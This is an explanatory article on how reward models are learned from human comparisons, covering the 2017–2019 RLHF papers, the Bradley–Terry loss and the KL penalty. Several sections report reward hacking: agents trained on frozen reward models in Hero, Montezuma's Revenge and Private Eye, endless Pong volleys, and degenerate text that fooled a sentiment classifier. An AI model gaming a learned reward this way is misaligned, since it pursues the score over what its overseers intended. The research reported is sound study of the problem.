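# Reward models learned from human comparisons, 2017 to 2020

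## How a reward can be learned from human comparisons

A reward model is a neural network trained on human judgments of which of several examples is better. It scores a behavior or a piece of text, and the scores are used to train a second system. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method in four papers between 2017 and 2020, first on simulated robots and Atari video games and then on language models. It became a standard step in training chat assistants under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

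Reinforcement learning trains a system, the agent, by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels of a game screen, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. The goal of training is to maximize the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting a little less than earlier ones. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called the policy. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more probable. The reward function is the rule that assigns rewards to events. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but for most things people want done, somebody has to write the reward function.

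Writing a reward function by hand is often hard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward has to be computed from the robot's sensor readings, and there is no obvious formula for "clean" in terms of those readings. A designer could use a rough stand-in, such as a penalty for every object a camera detects on the table, but the robot could then avoid every penalty by sweeping the plates onto the floor.

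Demonstrations avoid the need to write a reward formula. The agent can imitate them, or an algorithm can infer a reward function from them (inverse reinforcement learning). Both methods need a person who can perform the task, and few people can steer a robot with many joints and a body unlike their own. A person could also give rewards directly, but deep reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of experience, and someone would have to watch all of it.

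Christiano and colleagues therefore set four requirements for a solution:

1. It should handle tasks where people can recognize good behavior but cannot necessarily demonstrate it.
2. People without expertise should be able to teach the agent.
3. It should scale to large problems.
4. It should use little of people's time.

People can compare attempts at a task they cannot demonstrate themselves. For example, someone who could not make a one-legged robot do a backflip can still tell which of two attempts came closer.

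### Earlier work

In 2009, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER, a method for learning a reward from people. A person watches an agent and rewards or criticizes it as it acts. TAMER learns to predict this human reward and picks the action with the highest predicted immediate reward. Knox and Stone ignored later rewards because, according to *Learning User Preferences via Reinforcement Learning with Spatial Interface Valuing* (2019), they took a trainer's feedback to already be a full judgment of the long-term merit of recent behavior. TAMER's early tasks were simple, and an agent could learn them quickly. *Deep TAMER* (2017) extended the method to the Atari game Bowling, where nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes and every agent met or exceeded its trainer's average score.

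In 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli designed a method that would show a person two short stretches of behavior and ask which is better. Christiano and colleagues adopted this way of asking for comparisons. But Wilson's group assumed that the reward measured distance from some unknown target policy, and they tested their method on answers drawn from their own statistical model rather than from people.

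In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) asked an expert to compare whole trajectories, or runs from start to finish. The expert ranks each new run against the best one so far, and the algorithm chooses the next policy to show partly by how informative the expert's answer would be. On two small benchmarks, a car that must climb a hill and a simulated cancer treatment, the method matched inverse reinforcement learning after about 15 rankings. A program simulated the expert in both. Akrour and colleagues published a related method in 2014, and Christiano and colleagues describe their approach as basically the same as these two.

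The 2017 work differed from earlier systems mostly in scale. The earlier systems scored behavior as a weighted sum of features. Christiano and colleagues call those features hand-coded, though in *APRIL* a clustering algorithm built them from sensor data. The 2017 reward model was a deep network, which in the Atari games worked from raw screen images. The raters were real people, mostly contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They compared clips of one to two seconds, which the paper calls segments. Because short segments were quick to judge, the experiments gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's with less than ten times as much human time.

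### The training loop

The 2017 system keeps two things in training, a policy and a reward model, and runs three processes:

1. The policy acts in the environment. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to maximize the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system cuts pairs of segments out of the recorded behavior and sends them to a person, who compares them.
3. Ordinary supervised learning refits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.

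Three processes run at once: the policy produces recordings for the rater, the rater's judgments train the reward model, and the reward model's updated predictions train the policy. Because the reward changes during training, the researchers chose policy gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly and cope fairly well with such changes.

A rater could choose either segment, call it a tie, or answer "can't tell". A tie counted as half a vote for each side, and the system discarded "can't tell" answers. The average answer took three to five seconds. Single frames would have been quicker to look at, but raters needed a while just to understand what they were seeing, so longer segments gave much more information per judgment. The researchers chose the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to segment length. They asked for comparisons instead of scores because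 people's comparisons were more consistent, especially on the robot tasks.

The reward model was an ensemble of three networks. Each trained on its own random resample of the comparisons, with about a third of the data held out to check for overfitting. The system normalized the networks' outputs and averaged them. It also used the ensemble to choose which pairs to ask people about. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had each network predict the winner, and kept the pairs on which the three disagreed most. The paper calls this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks picking pairs at random worked better.

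It also matters when people are asked for labels. In *online* collection, people label segments throughout training, so the reward model continues to be trained on the current policy's behavior. In *offline* collection, people provide all the labels before training starts. In *batched* collection, people label in large rounds, and the policy trains between rounds. The 2017 system worked online. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy at the start, and the rate of labeling fell during training.

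Many of the experiments replaced human judgments with *synthetic labels*, where a program that knows the true reward answers each comparison by picking the segment with more of it. Synthetic labels are cheap and free of error, which makes them useful for testing the rest of the method.

### From a comparison to a reward

A comparison says only which segment won, while the policy needs a number at every step. The link is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a score and makes the chance that one item beats another depend on the difference between their scores. Chess ratings work in much the same way. Christiano and colleagues take a segment's score to be the sum of the predicted rewards $\hat r$ over its steps, so that the chance of a person preferring segment 1 to segment 2 is

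$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r_t^{1}}{\exp \sum_t \hat r_t^{1} + \exp \sum_t \hat r_t^{2}}$$

Training then minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to what the person actually chose:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\, \mu_1 \log \hat P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log \hat P(2 \succ 1) \,\right]$$

The sum runs over all comparisons. The label $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$ is (1, 0) if the person chose segment 1, (0, 1) for segment 2, and (½, ½) for a tie.

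Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2.0 in the first segment and 1.0 in the second. The formula gives $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or 0.731, as the chance that a person prefers the first. If the person picks the first, the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. If the person picks the second, the loss is −log 0.269 = 1.313, and repeated updates on this comparison lower the first sum and raise the second, eventually making the second larger.

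People sometimes press the wrong key, even when one segment is plainly better. The formula does not account for this. At a difference of 10 points, it gives a contrary answer a probability below one in 20,000, so a single slip would produce a loss of 10. The researchers therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. This changes the prediction in the example to 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.708 and limits the loss from any contrary answer to about 3.

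| Person's answer | Loss, plain formula | Loss with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| First segment | 0.313 | 0.345 |
| Second segment | 1.313 | 1.231 |
| Tie | 0.813 | 0.788 |
| Can't tell | not used | not used |

Comparisons between segments of equal length cannot determine whether a constant has been added to the reward at every step. If a constant *c* is added at each step of two segments that both last *k* steps, both sums rise by *kc*, and the factor $e^{kc}$ appears in every term of the fraction and cancels. The predicted probability and the loss don't change, so no amount of data can reveal the constant. The system handles this by normalizing the predicted rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread before using them to train the policy.

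Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change which policy is best if all runs have the same length. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows how it can when lengths vary. In a task where the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, adding 2 to each step's reward makes the agent gain 1 point per step instead, so the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Both reward functions fit the comparisons equally well. Christiano and colleagues had removed early endings from all their tasks, but their stated reason was that ending an episode when the robot falls over reveals information about the task.

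### Do people judge a segment by its summed reward?

The formula counts only the reward inside the segment, but Knox and colleagues argue that people also consider where the agent ends up. In the task with a reward of −1 per step, suppose the agent starts five steps from the goal. In one segment it takes two steps toward the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both segments sum to −2, so the formula predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either one, yet nearly anyone would pick the first.

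They propose that people judge by regret, the amount by which a segment falls short of the best possible play. Write *V* for the total reward that perfect play would collect from a given position. If chance plays no part, then

regret = *V*(start) − [summed reward + *V*(end)]

The segment that approaches the goal has regret −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the one that retreats has regret −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With regret in place of summed reward, the same logistic formula gives the first segment a 98% chance of being preferred.

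To test this on people, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a game in which a van crosses a grid to a destination, and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for pure guessing, which means they typically gave about 57%, 54% and 50% probability to the choice a person made. Regret predicted the choices best, but by a smaller margin than the coin-flip example suggests. When the researchers learned rewards from these data, regret did better with few comparisons, while both formulas led to nearly optimal policies with many. The data also favored summed reward somewhat, because the researchers had gathered a second round of comparisons solely to improve its results.

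It is less clear how far the objection applies to the 2017 experiments. Christiano and colleagues told raters to pick the clip in which better things happen and to decide only on events they actually saw, which steers people toward judging by summed reward. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) trained people to judge by either summed reward or regret, and each group's answers moved toward the rule it had learned. Changing only the wording of the question had a weaker and less consistent effect, so the 2017 instructions alone probably did not ensure that raters judged by summed reward.

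Synthetic labels cannot show whether the assumption holds either, because the program that generates them chooses by summed reward and so satisfies it by construction. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids simulating short-segment judgments this way, because labels based on summed reward do not match the judgments people give. It compares whole trajectories instead, even though this makes it harder to work out which step deserved the credit.

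The regret model also has a weakness, because it assumes the judge knows what perfect play looks like. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes a less demanding rule, in which people judge by summed reward plus the reward they expect to follow. For example, someone who wrongly believes that a grid wraps around at its edge may prefer a robot that walks away from the treasure. Under the regret model, an algorithm that knows the grid has an edge would conclude that the person likes the edge. Under Marklund and Van Roy's model, the mistake affects the person's estimate of future reward but not the reward the algorithm learns. Their model also recovers a suitable reward if people actually judge by summed reward alone, whereas a summed-reward model generally fails to do so if people judge by Marklund and Van Roy's rule.

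One piece of their evidence is weak. They cite the 2017 finding that learned rewards were higher for behavior that tends to come before a reward, and take it as a sign that people consider the future when they choose. But Christiano and colleagues reported that effect for runs with 1,400 synthetic labels, which came from a program that did not look ahead. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, also doubt that people know the optimal policy. They assume only that the judge can roughly guess how the policy shown would continue, and they train the policy directly from comparisons, without a reward model.

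The choice of formula can matter a great deal in principle. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, construct a world with three states: a waiting room worth 0, a stepping stone worth −1, and a prize worth a large amount *M*. Collecting the prize sends the agent back to the waiting room for a long time. A judge who looks ahead will like the stepping stone because it leads to the prize. A reward model that treats this preference as reward may give the stepping stone a small positive value. A value of *M*/20 is enough that the best policy under the learned reward stays on the stepping stone forever, receiving a true reward of −1 at every step, the worst average possible in this world. The example depends on a prize the agent can rarely reach and a stepping stone where it can stay, so it shows that the danger exists but gives little evidence of how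 common it is.

### One scale for many people

Even if every rater judged by summed reward, the Bradley–Terry model would still require all their answers to fit one scale. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) show that the formula holds exactly if each output has a fixed true score, each rater adds a personal bias, and the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavy tails. Nothing guarantees that shape, but Sun and colleagues argue that it hardly matters, since a reward model only needs to put outputs in the right order. Their argument is convincing for picking the best of several finished outputs, but less so when training adds up rewards over many steps or averages them over many outputs, because the sizes of the gaps between rewards then matter too.

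Disagreement between people is a harder problem, because a single score for each answer cannot always represent what most of them prefer. In an example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), one person ranks three answers C, A, B, another B, C, A, and the third A, B, C. Each person is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, and no three scores can reproduce these majority preferences. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), rankings of three or more outputs are needed to identify which kinds of raters a pool contains, because pairwise answers are not enough. *Mind the Gap* (2026) proves learning guarantees that hold when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, with an added term for the misfit, but it also assumes a single score and so cannot fully capture circular preferences. The Bradley–Terry model seems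 a reasonable approximation when raters mostly agree, but if they split into groups with different preferences, the learned score is a blend that may not match anyone's view.

### From segments to text

Language models fit into this scheme with few changes. The prompt is the observation and the written output is the behavior. The reward model takes both as input and gives one score for the complete output. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the same formula as before is applied to the difference between the scores of two outputs, with a single score in place of each sum. The policy is the language model itself, and the later papers add a penalty that keeps it close to the model it started from.

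The regret objection is much weaker here. Two outputs that answer the same prompt have the same starting point, so *V*(start) cancels, and both are finished, so no further reward is expected after either one. Knox and colleagues note that regret and summed reward coincide under these conditions. The two can differ again when raters compare parts of a longer conversation. The problem of disagreement between raters still applies fully and is probably worse, since people disagree more about good writing than about whether a robot moved to the right.

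The free constant also carries over. If raters only compare outputs to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own constant without affecting any prediction, so the comparisons do not directly determine how an answer to one prompt ranks against an answer to another. The score also arrives only at the end, so the learning algorithm has to determine which of perhaps a hundred words contributed to it.

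## Experiments with simulated robots and Atari games, 2017 and 2018

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on tasks that already had a reward function. They hid the reward from the agent and used it only to measure its performance. Eight tasks used simulated robots. In five of these the robot had to move to the right, in one it had to reach a target with its arm, and in two it had to balance poles. The other seven tasks were Atari games. They blacked out the score in every game, since a network could otherwise have inferred the reward from the screen.

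Raters compared 700 pairs of segments for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. For comparison, the researchers also trained agents on synthetic labels and on the true reward. Those results average five runs per robot task and three per game, but each result with human labels comes from a single run.

Reinforcement learning results vary a lot from run to run. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), Matthew Rahtz describes rerunning settings that had already worked on a very simple task, moving a dot to the center of a square. Only one run in three succeeded. Small differences between human and synthetic labels in the 2017 results therefore mean little.

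On the robot tasks, training with 700 labels nearly matched training on the true reward, but was less stable. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where human labels did clearly better. This was partly due to the instructions, which told raters to look first at whether the robot was standing upright and only then at its speed. That helped the robot learn to walk. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less.

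The Atari results were mixed:

- In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic labels matched or came close to the true reward.
- In Seaquest and Q\*bert, synthetic labels eventually got near that level, but more slowly.
- In Breakout and Space Invaders they never reached it, though the agents improved substantially.
- Human labels usually did as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse. Often they were worth about as much as 40% fewer synthetic labels.
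- In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short segments of that game are confusing to watch.
- In Enduro, a racing game, human labels beat both synthetic labels and the true reward. An agent that acts at random rarely passes another car, so it rarely earns anything, but raters gave credit for any progress toward passing.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used a different learning algorithm, DQN, which estimates the long-term value of each action. With synthetic labels alone, DQN scored about 1,600 in Enduro, where the 2017 algorithm had scored 0. The 2017 Enduro result therefore looks less general, because the human raters had apparently made up for a weakness in that algorithm's exploration. But the change of algorithm lowered the BeamRider score from about 10,000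 to 3,000.

### New behaviors and costs

The researchers also taught three behaviors for which no reward function existed. The one-legged Hopper robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. An Enduro agent learned to drive level with other cars from about 1,300 comparisons, although changes in the background disrupted this behavior. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, and the evidence that the training worked is video because there was no score to measure.

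Training one Atari agent took about $25 of computing and 5 hours of labeling, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns.

Rahtz's reimplementation took eight months of spare time and about $850 of computing. One bug, a missing normalization of the pixel data, took a couple of months to find because the reward model predicted comparisons accurately even though the policy was not learning. Rahtz eventually trained a Pong agent on synthetic labels and an Enduro agent on human ones. A smaller reimplementation by the software company AE Studio, *DIY RLHF*, taught an agent to balance a pole in under 30 minutes. Its Pong agent always missed the ball in the top half of the screen, and its Donkey Kong agent got stuck near the first ladder. AE Studio attributes both failures to too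 little training. These projects confirm that the method can work, but they did not retest the robot tasks or most of the games.

### Which parts of the design mattered

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Christiano and colleagues changed one at a time and retrained with synthetic labels.

On the robot tasks, using single frames instead of segments made performance much worse for the same number of comparisons. The researchers did not run this test on the Atari games.

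**Comparisons or scores.** In another test, the program gave the true total reward of each segment, and the reward model learned to predict it. On the robot tasks this worked much worse than comparisons, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict. On Atari, where the system used little more than the sign of each reward, neither method was consistently better.

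A program gave the answers in both cases, so the test could not address the researchers' main reason for using comparisons, that people make them more consistently. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) provides some evidence from people, who scored an agent in real time. The system turned their scores into comparisons between nearby moments, and a reward model trained on these did better than one trained on the raw scores when the feedback was of high quality. But Metz, Geiszl and colleagues found in simulations that other kinds of feedback, including ratings from 1 to 10, could match or beat comparisons (*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, 2025). The advantage of comparisons probably depends on the task and on how people make mistakes.

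Choosing pairs for comparison at random seems a sensible default. Ibarz and colleagues found no benefit from choosing pairs by disagreement between reward networks, a method that had already done worse than random choice on some of the 2017 tasks. It also slowed training, so they used one network and random pairs. Rahtz's code repository, *learning from human preferences*, also uses random pairs, because early experiments succeeded more often that way. Rahtz suggests that asking about the most uncertain cases may put too much weight on strange ones. In *LEMUR* (2026), Adikari, Peng and colleagues got only a modest gain from choosing uncertain pairs on simulated control tasks.

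### Why early labels produced endless volleys

Agents did particularly badly when all the labels were collected at the start of training. In Pong, some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so they played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves.

The reward model was trained only on the behavior of an untrained policy. Such a policy misses most balls and hardly ever wins a point, so the reward model probably learned that missing the ball is bad but little about the value of getting it past the opponent. The policy then maximized this incomplete reward by returning the ball forever. If labeling had continued, raters would have compared these volleys with segments in which the agent scored, and preferred the scoring.

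Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training. Metz and colleagues instead trained their reward models entirely in advance, on 10,000 segments per task, and in three environments the resulting agents could match an expert. The segments came from agents at many stages of training, so the labels covered both poor and skilled play. This suggests that early labels can be enough if they cover the behavior the policy will later reach. But Metz and colleagues got that coverage from agents trained on the true reward, which would not exist in a real application. Even with that coverage, their agents fell well short of an expert on Ant and Swimmer.

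### Adding demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues started from two problems with learning from comparisons alone. An agent that explores at random may never reach the interesting parts of a game, which leaves people with nothing useful to compare. Comparisons also carry little information, since a choice between two segments conveys at most one bit. Raters labeled about 750 pairs an hour, so an hour of work yields only a few hundred bits.

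Their solution was to begin with demonstrations:

1. An expert game tester plays between three and nine episodes of the game.
2. The policy learns to imitate this play.
3. The policy plays by itself, and a rater compares 500 pairs of segments from the result.
4. In some experiments, a program pairs each of these 1,000 segments with a random segment from the demonstrations and records the demonstration as better. This gives 1,000 extra labels at no human cost.
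5. The reward model trains on all the labels. The policy then trains on the demonstrations again, this time using the learned rewards as well.
6. For 500 rounds, the policy plays 100,000 steps, the rater compares new segments, and the reward model trains on the enlarged set.

The full schedule used 6,800 requested labels, and other runs used as few as 1,133. Most experiments used synthetic labels. Six of the nine games came from the 2017 paper, and the researchers added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because those three are hard to explore.

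The agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye without demonstrations. In Q\*bert, agents trained with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels did better than agents trained with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, helped significantly. Demonstrations usually halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. They hurt performance in Enduro, where the demonstrator played relatively poorly.

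The combined method beat imitation alone in 7 of the 9 games according to the paper's abstract, but in all except Private Eye according to its results section. In Private Eye, comparisons made the agent much worse unless the researchers also used the automatic labels.

The table shows average scores for the demonstrator, for agents trained with demonstrations and 6,800 requested labels plus automatic ones, and for agents trained with demonstrations and the true reward.

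| Game | Demonstrator | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

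Agents trained on learned rewards scored higher than agents trained on the true reward in Pong and Private Eye, but far lower in Hero and Seaquest. Agents trained on the true reward had an advantage because they received it at every step, whereas the labels used to learn a reward covered less than 1% of the agent's experience.

In Seaquest, the agent controls a submarine that must surface for air, but it never learned to surface. Ibarz and colleagues had replaced the end of the game with a small penalty, and the agent could more than make up for it by staying underwater and shooting. Comparisons also made it hard to learn how much more valuable it was to rescue divers. The label is the same whether a segment worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 or one worth 100. The reward model can learn the difference only if its training data also includes comparisons with rewards in between.

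The paper calls the results in Pong and Enduro superhuman, but the only human in the comparison was the demonstrator, who on average lost to the computer in Pong and never scored above 0 in that game. "Better than this demonstrator" would be more accurate. Breakout could also meet that standard, since the agent scored 85 and the demonstrator's best score was 79, though the agent's results in Breakout varied a lot between runs.

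Later work supports combining kinds of feedback. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) fits a single reward function to demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops, using a separate statistical model of how each kind of feedback arises. On simulated benchmarks, this did better than learning from any one kind alone.

### Human against synthetic labels

Ibarz and colleagues also trained agents with demonstrations and comparisons from contractors. Human labels beat synthetic ones only in Beamrider. They did about as well in most games and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The researchers list four possible reasons for a low score:

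1. The reward model fits the labels badly.
2. The agent fails to maximize the learned reward.
3. Raters make mistakes.
4. Raters want something different from what the game score measures.

When the labels are synthetic, an agent can perform poorly only because the learned reward fits the true reward badly or because the agent fails to maximize the learned reward. To check the fit, the researchers plotted learned reward against true reward over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. The two rewards agreed reasonably well in most games, especially over the longer stretches, so poor fit was usually not the main problem.

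"Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" (2018) measured the effect of labeling mistakes by adding errors to the synthetic labels. Human raters had mislabeled between 5% and 10% of pairs. Errors at that rate had little effect in most games but greatly reduced performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

Raters' preferences strongly affected the agents' behavior. In Pong and Breakout, raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. They also favored segments in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. They may have meant to encourage exploration, but the agent ended up repeating fruitless behavior in the places they had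 rewarded. In the 2017 Enduro experiment, by contrast, raters' credit for partial progress had helped the agent.

More recent results with human raters are similarly uneven. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents for simulated robots averaged 78.6 with synthetic labels and 75.5 with human ones across seven datasets. Most of the gap came from a two-legged walker, which scored 108.1 with synthetic labels and 90.8 with human ones on one dataset. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers gave 400 comparisons for a robot learning to open a window. PEBBLE, a later comparison-based method, did poorly with so few labels, while a system that started from a rough handwritten reward and learned corrections to it did much better. However, the volunteers could see each segment's total reward on the screen, which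 made comparing segments easier than judging from the video alone.

### Training a new agent on a finished reward model

Ibarz and colleagues normally trained the policy and the reward model together. To test whether a finished reward model could train a new agent, they took the reward model from each game's most successful run with synthetic labels, stopped updating it, and trained an agent on it from scratch.

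Training with a fixed reward model did not significantly improve the results in any game, even though the reward was good from the beginning, and the results in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye were much worse. In these three games, the predicted reward rose sharply during training while the true score collapsed. The agent had found behavior that earned a high predicted reward but a low score in the game, which is known as reward hacking. A program had provided the labels, so human error cannot explain this.

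One cause of reward hacking was that the learned rewards matched the true ones less well over short stretches than over long ones, and in some games an agent could exploit rewards that came at slightly the wrong moment. During normal training, this kind of exploit would soon appear in the segments sent for labeling, the rater would mark it as worse, and the reward model would change. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in performance from such exploits during normal training, especially with noisy labels, but persistent reward hacking occurred only when they froze the reward model.

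In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied frozen reward models in more detail than the 2018 paper, using synthetic labels. On the Half-Cheetah robot, they varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of labeling while keeping the number of labels the same. With more training between rounds, the original agent performed better, but new agents trained on its reward model performed worse. This is probably because a better agent produces mostly good behavior for labeling, so the reward model learns little about how to get from bad behavior to good, which is what a new agent needs.

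McKinney and colleagues also found a use for the ensemble of reward networks that Ibarz and colleagues had dropped. In a small simulated world with two rooms, the agent earned reward for staying in one of them. A single network sometimes gave high scores to places missing from its training data, and many new agents went there and earned almost no actual reward. Averaging five networks lowered these mistaken scores, and every new agent did at least as well as the original. The original agents did about equally well either way, so the usual practice of testing only them would not have revealed the difference. McKinney and colleagues caution that this result may not hold for larger problems.

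Comparing a learned reward with the true reward can also miss such problems. In the experiments by Metz and colleagues, reward models for Ant correlated closely with the true reward but produced poor agents, while models for a simulated humanoid correlated less closely but produced agents close to expert level.

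## The first use on language models, 2019

Unlike the robot and game experiments, most writing tasks have no true reward to compare the learned one with. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, moved the method to text because programs that score writing approximate human judgment poorly, and because people express complicated values mostly in language. A longer-term reason was that some proposals for supervising more capable AI, such as having two systems debate in front of a human judge, need models that communicate in words. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), the post announcing the work, adds that a reward learned for text could include criteria such as "don't lie".

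The starting point was a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model, with 774 million parameters. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and writes by drawing one token after another. Ziegler and colleagues treated every task as continuing a text:

1. GPT-2 writes four continuations of a prompt, and a labeler working for the data company Scale AI picks the best one.
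2. A copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer, which outputs a single number, trains on these choices and becomes the reward model.
3. Another copy of GPT-2 becomes the policy. A policy gradient algorithm called PPO trains it on two million outputs scored by the reward model.
4. In online runs, labelers also judge the policy's own outputs, and the reward model retrains 19 times along the way.

Asking about four options makes better use of a labeler's time, since most of the effort goes into reading the prompt. An earlier version asked for ratings from 1 to 10. Good labelers used the scale differently from one another, their scores drifted as the policy changed, and when most scores were 7 or 8, labelers could get past the quality checks with simple strategies.

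The loss extends the Bradley–Terry model from two options to four. If *x* is the prompt, $y_0$ to $y_3$ are the options and *b* is the labeler's choice, then

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}\right]$$

The paper's printed formula for the loss omits the minus sign. If the reward model scores the four options 2, 1, 0 and 0, the formula gives the first a 61% chance of being the labeler's choice, the second 22% and the others 8% each. The loss is 0.49 if the labeler picks the first option and 2.49 if the labeler picks one of the last two.

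### The KL penalty

The researchers first tested the policy training on a known reward. They trained a classifier to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones and used its score as the reward for continuing passages from novels. Without any other constraint, the policy produced the same string for different passages, beginning "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated such text 99.97% likely to be positive.

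To prevent this, Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward. If π is the policy and ρ the model it started from, the policy trains on

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$$

If an output is twice as probable under the policy as under ρ, the penalty is β × 0.69, where the constant β sets the penalty's strength. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the log ratio of the two probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

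The paper gives three purposes for the penalty. It keeps the outputs varied, and it keeps the policy close to text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In the style tasks, it is also part of the task, because labelers judged only the style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

The idea came from *Sequence Tutor*, in which Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) fine-tuned networks that generate melodies and descriptions of molecules. Their rewards, such as rules of music theory, captured only part of what makes a good melody, so they wanted to keep what the networks had already learned from data. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the objective further back, to work on optimal control by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007).

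Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) used the same penalty for chatbots in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They explained it by splitting the log ratio into a log ρ part, which rewards text that is probable under the original model, and a −log π part, which rewards variety. When Ziegler and colleagues tried a bonus for variety alone on the review classifier, the output was still gibberish, with slightly more varied words. The log ρ part therefore seems to keep the output readable.

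**What the best policy looks like.** For a given prompt, training maximizes the average of *R* over the policy's outputs. Since *r* equals β log $e^{r/\beta}$, the two terms combine:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}\right] = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

Now let *Z* be the sum of $\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over all outputs, and divide by it to get a proper probability distribution, $\pi^*(y) = \rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. The objective becomes

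$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^*)$$

*Z* does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore π\*, the original model with each output's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled.

Suppose the original model gives two outputs equal probability, and their rewards are 1 and 0. At β = 1 the weights are *e* and 1, so the best policy produces the first output 73% of the time. Its average reward is 0.73 and its penalty is 0.11, for a net of 0.62. Always producing the first output would give a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.69, for a net of 0.31, which is worse than the 0.5 from leaving the model unchanged. At β = 0.1 the weights are $e^{10}$ and 1, and the best policy produces the second output about once in 22,000 times.

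Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which cancels when they are divided by *Z*. Comparisons leave one such constant undetermined for each prompt, but it has no effect on the best policy.

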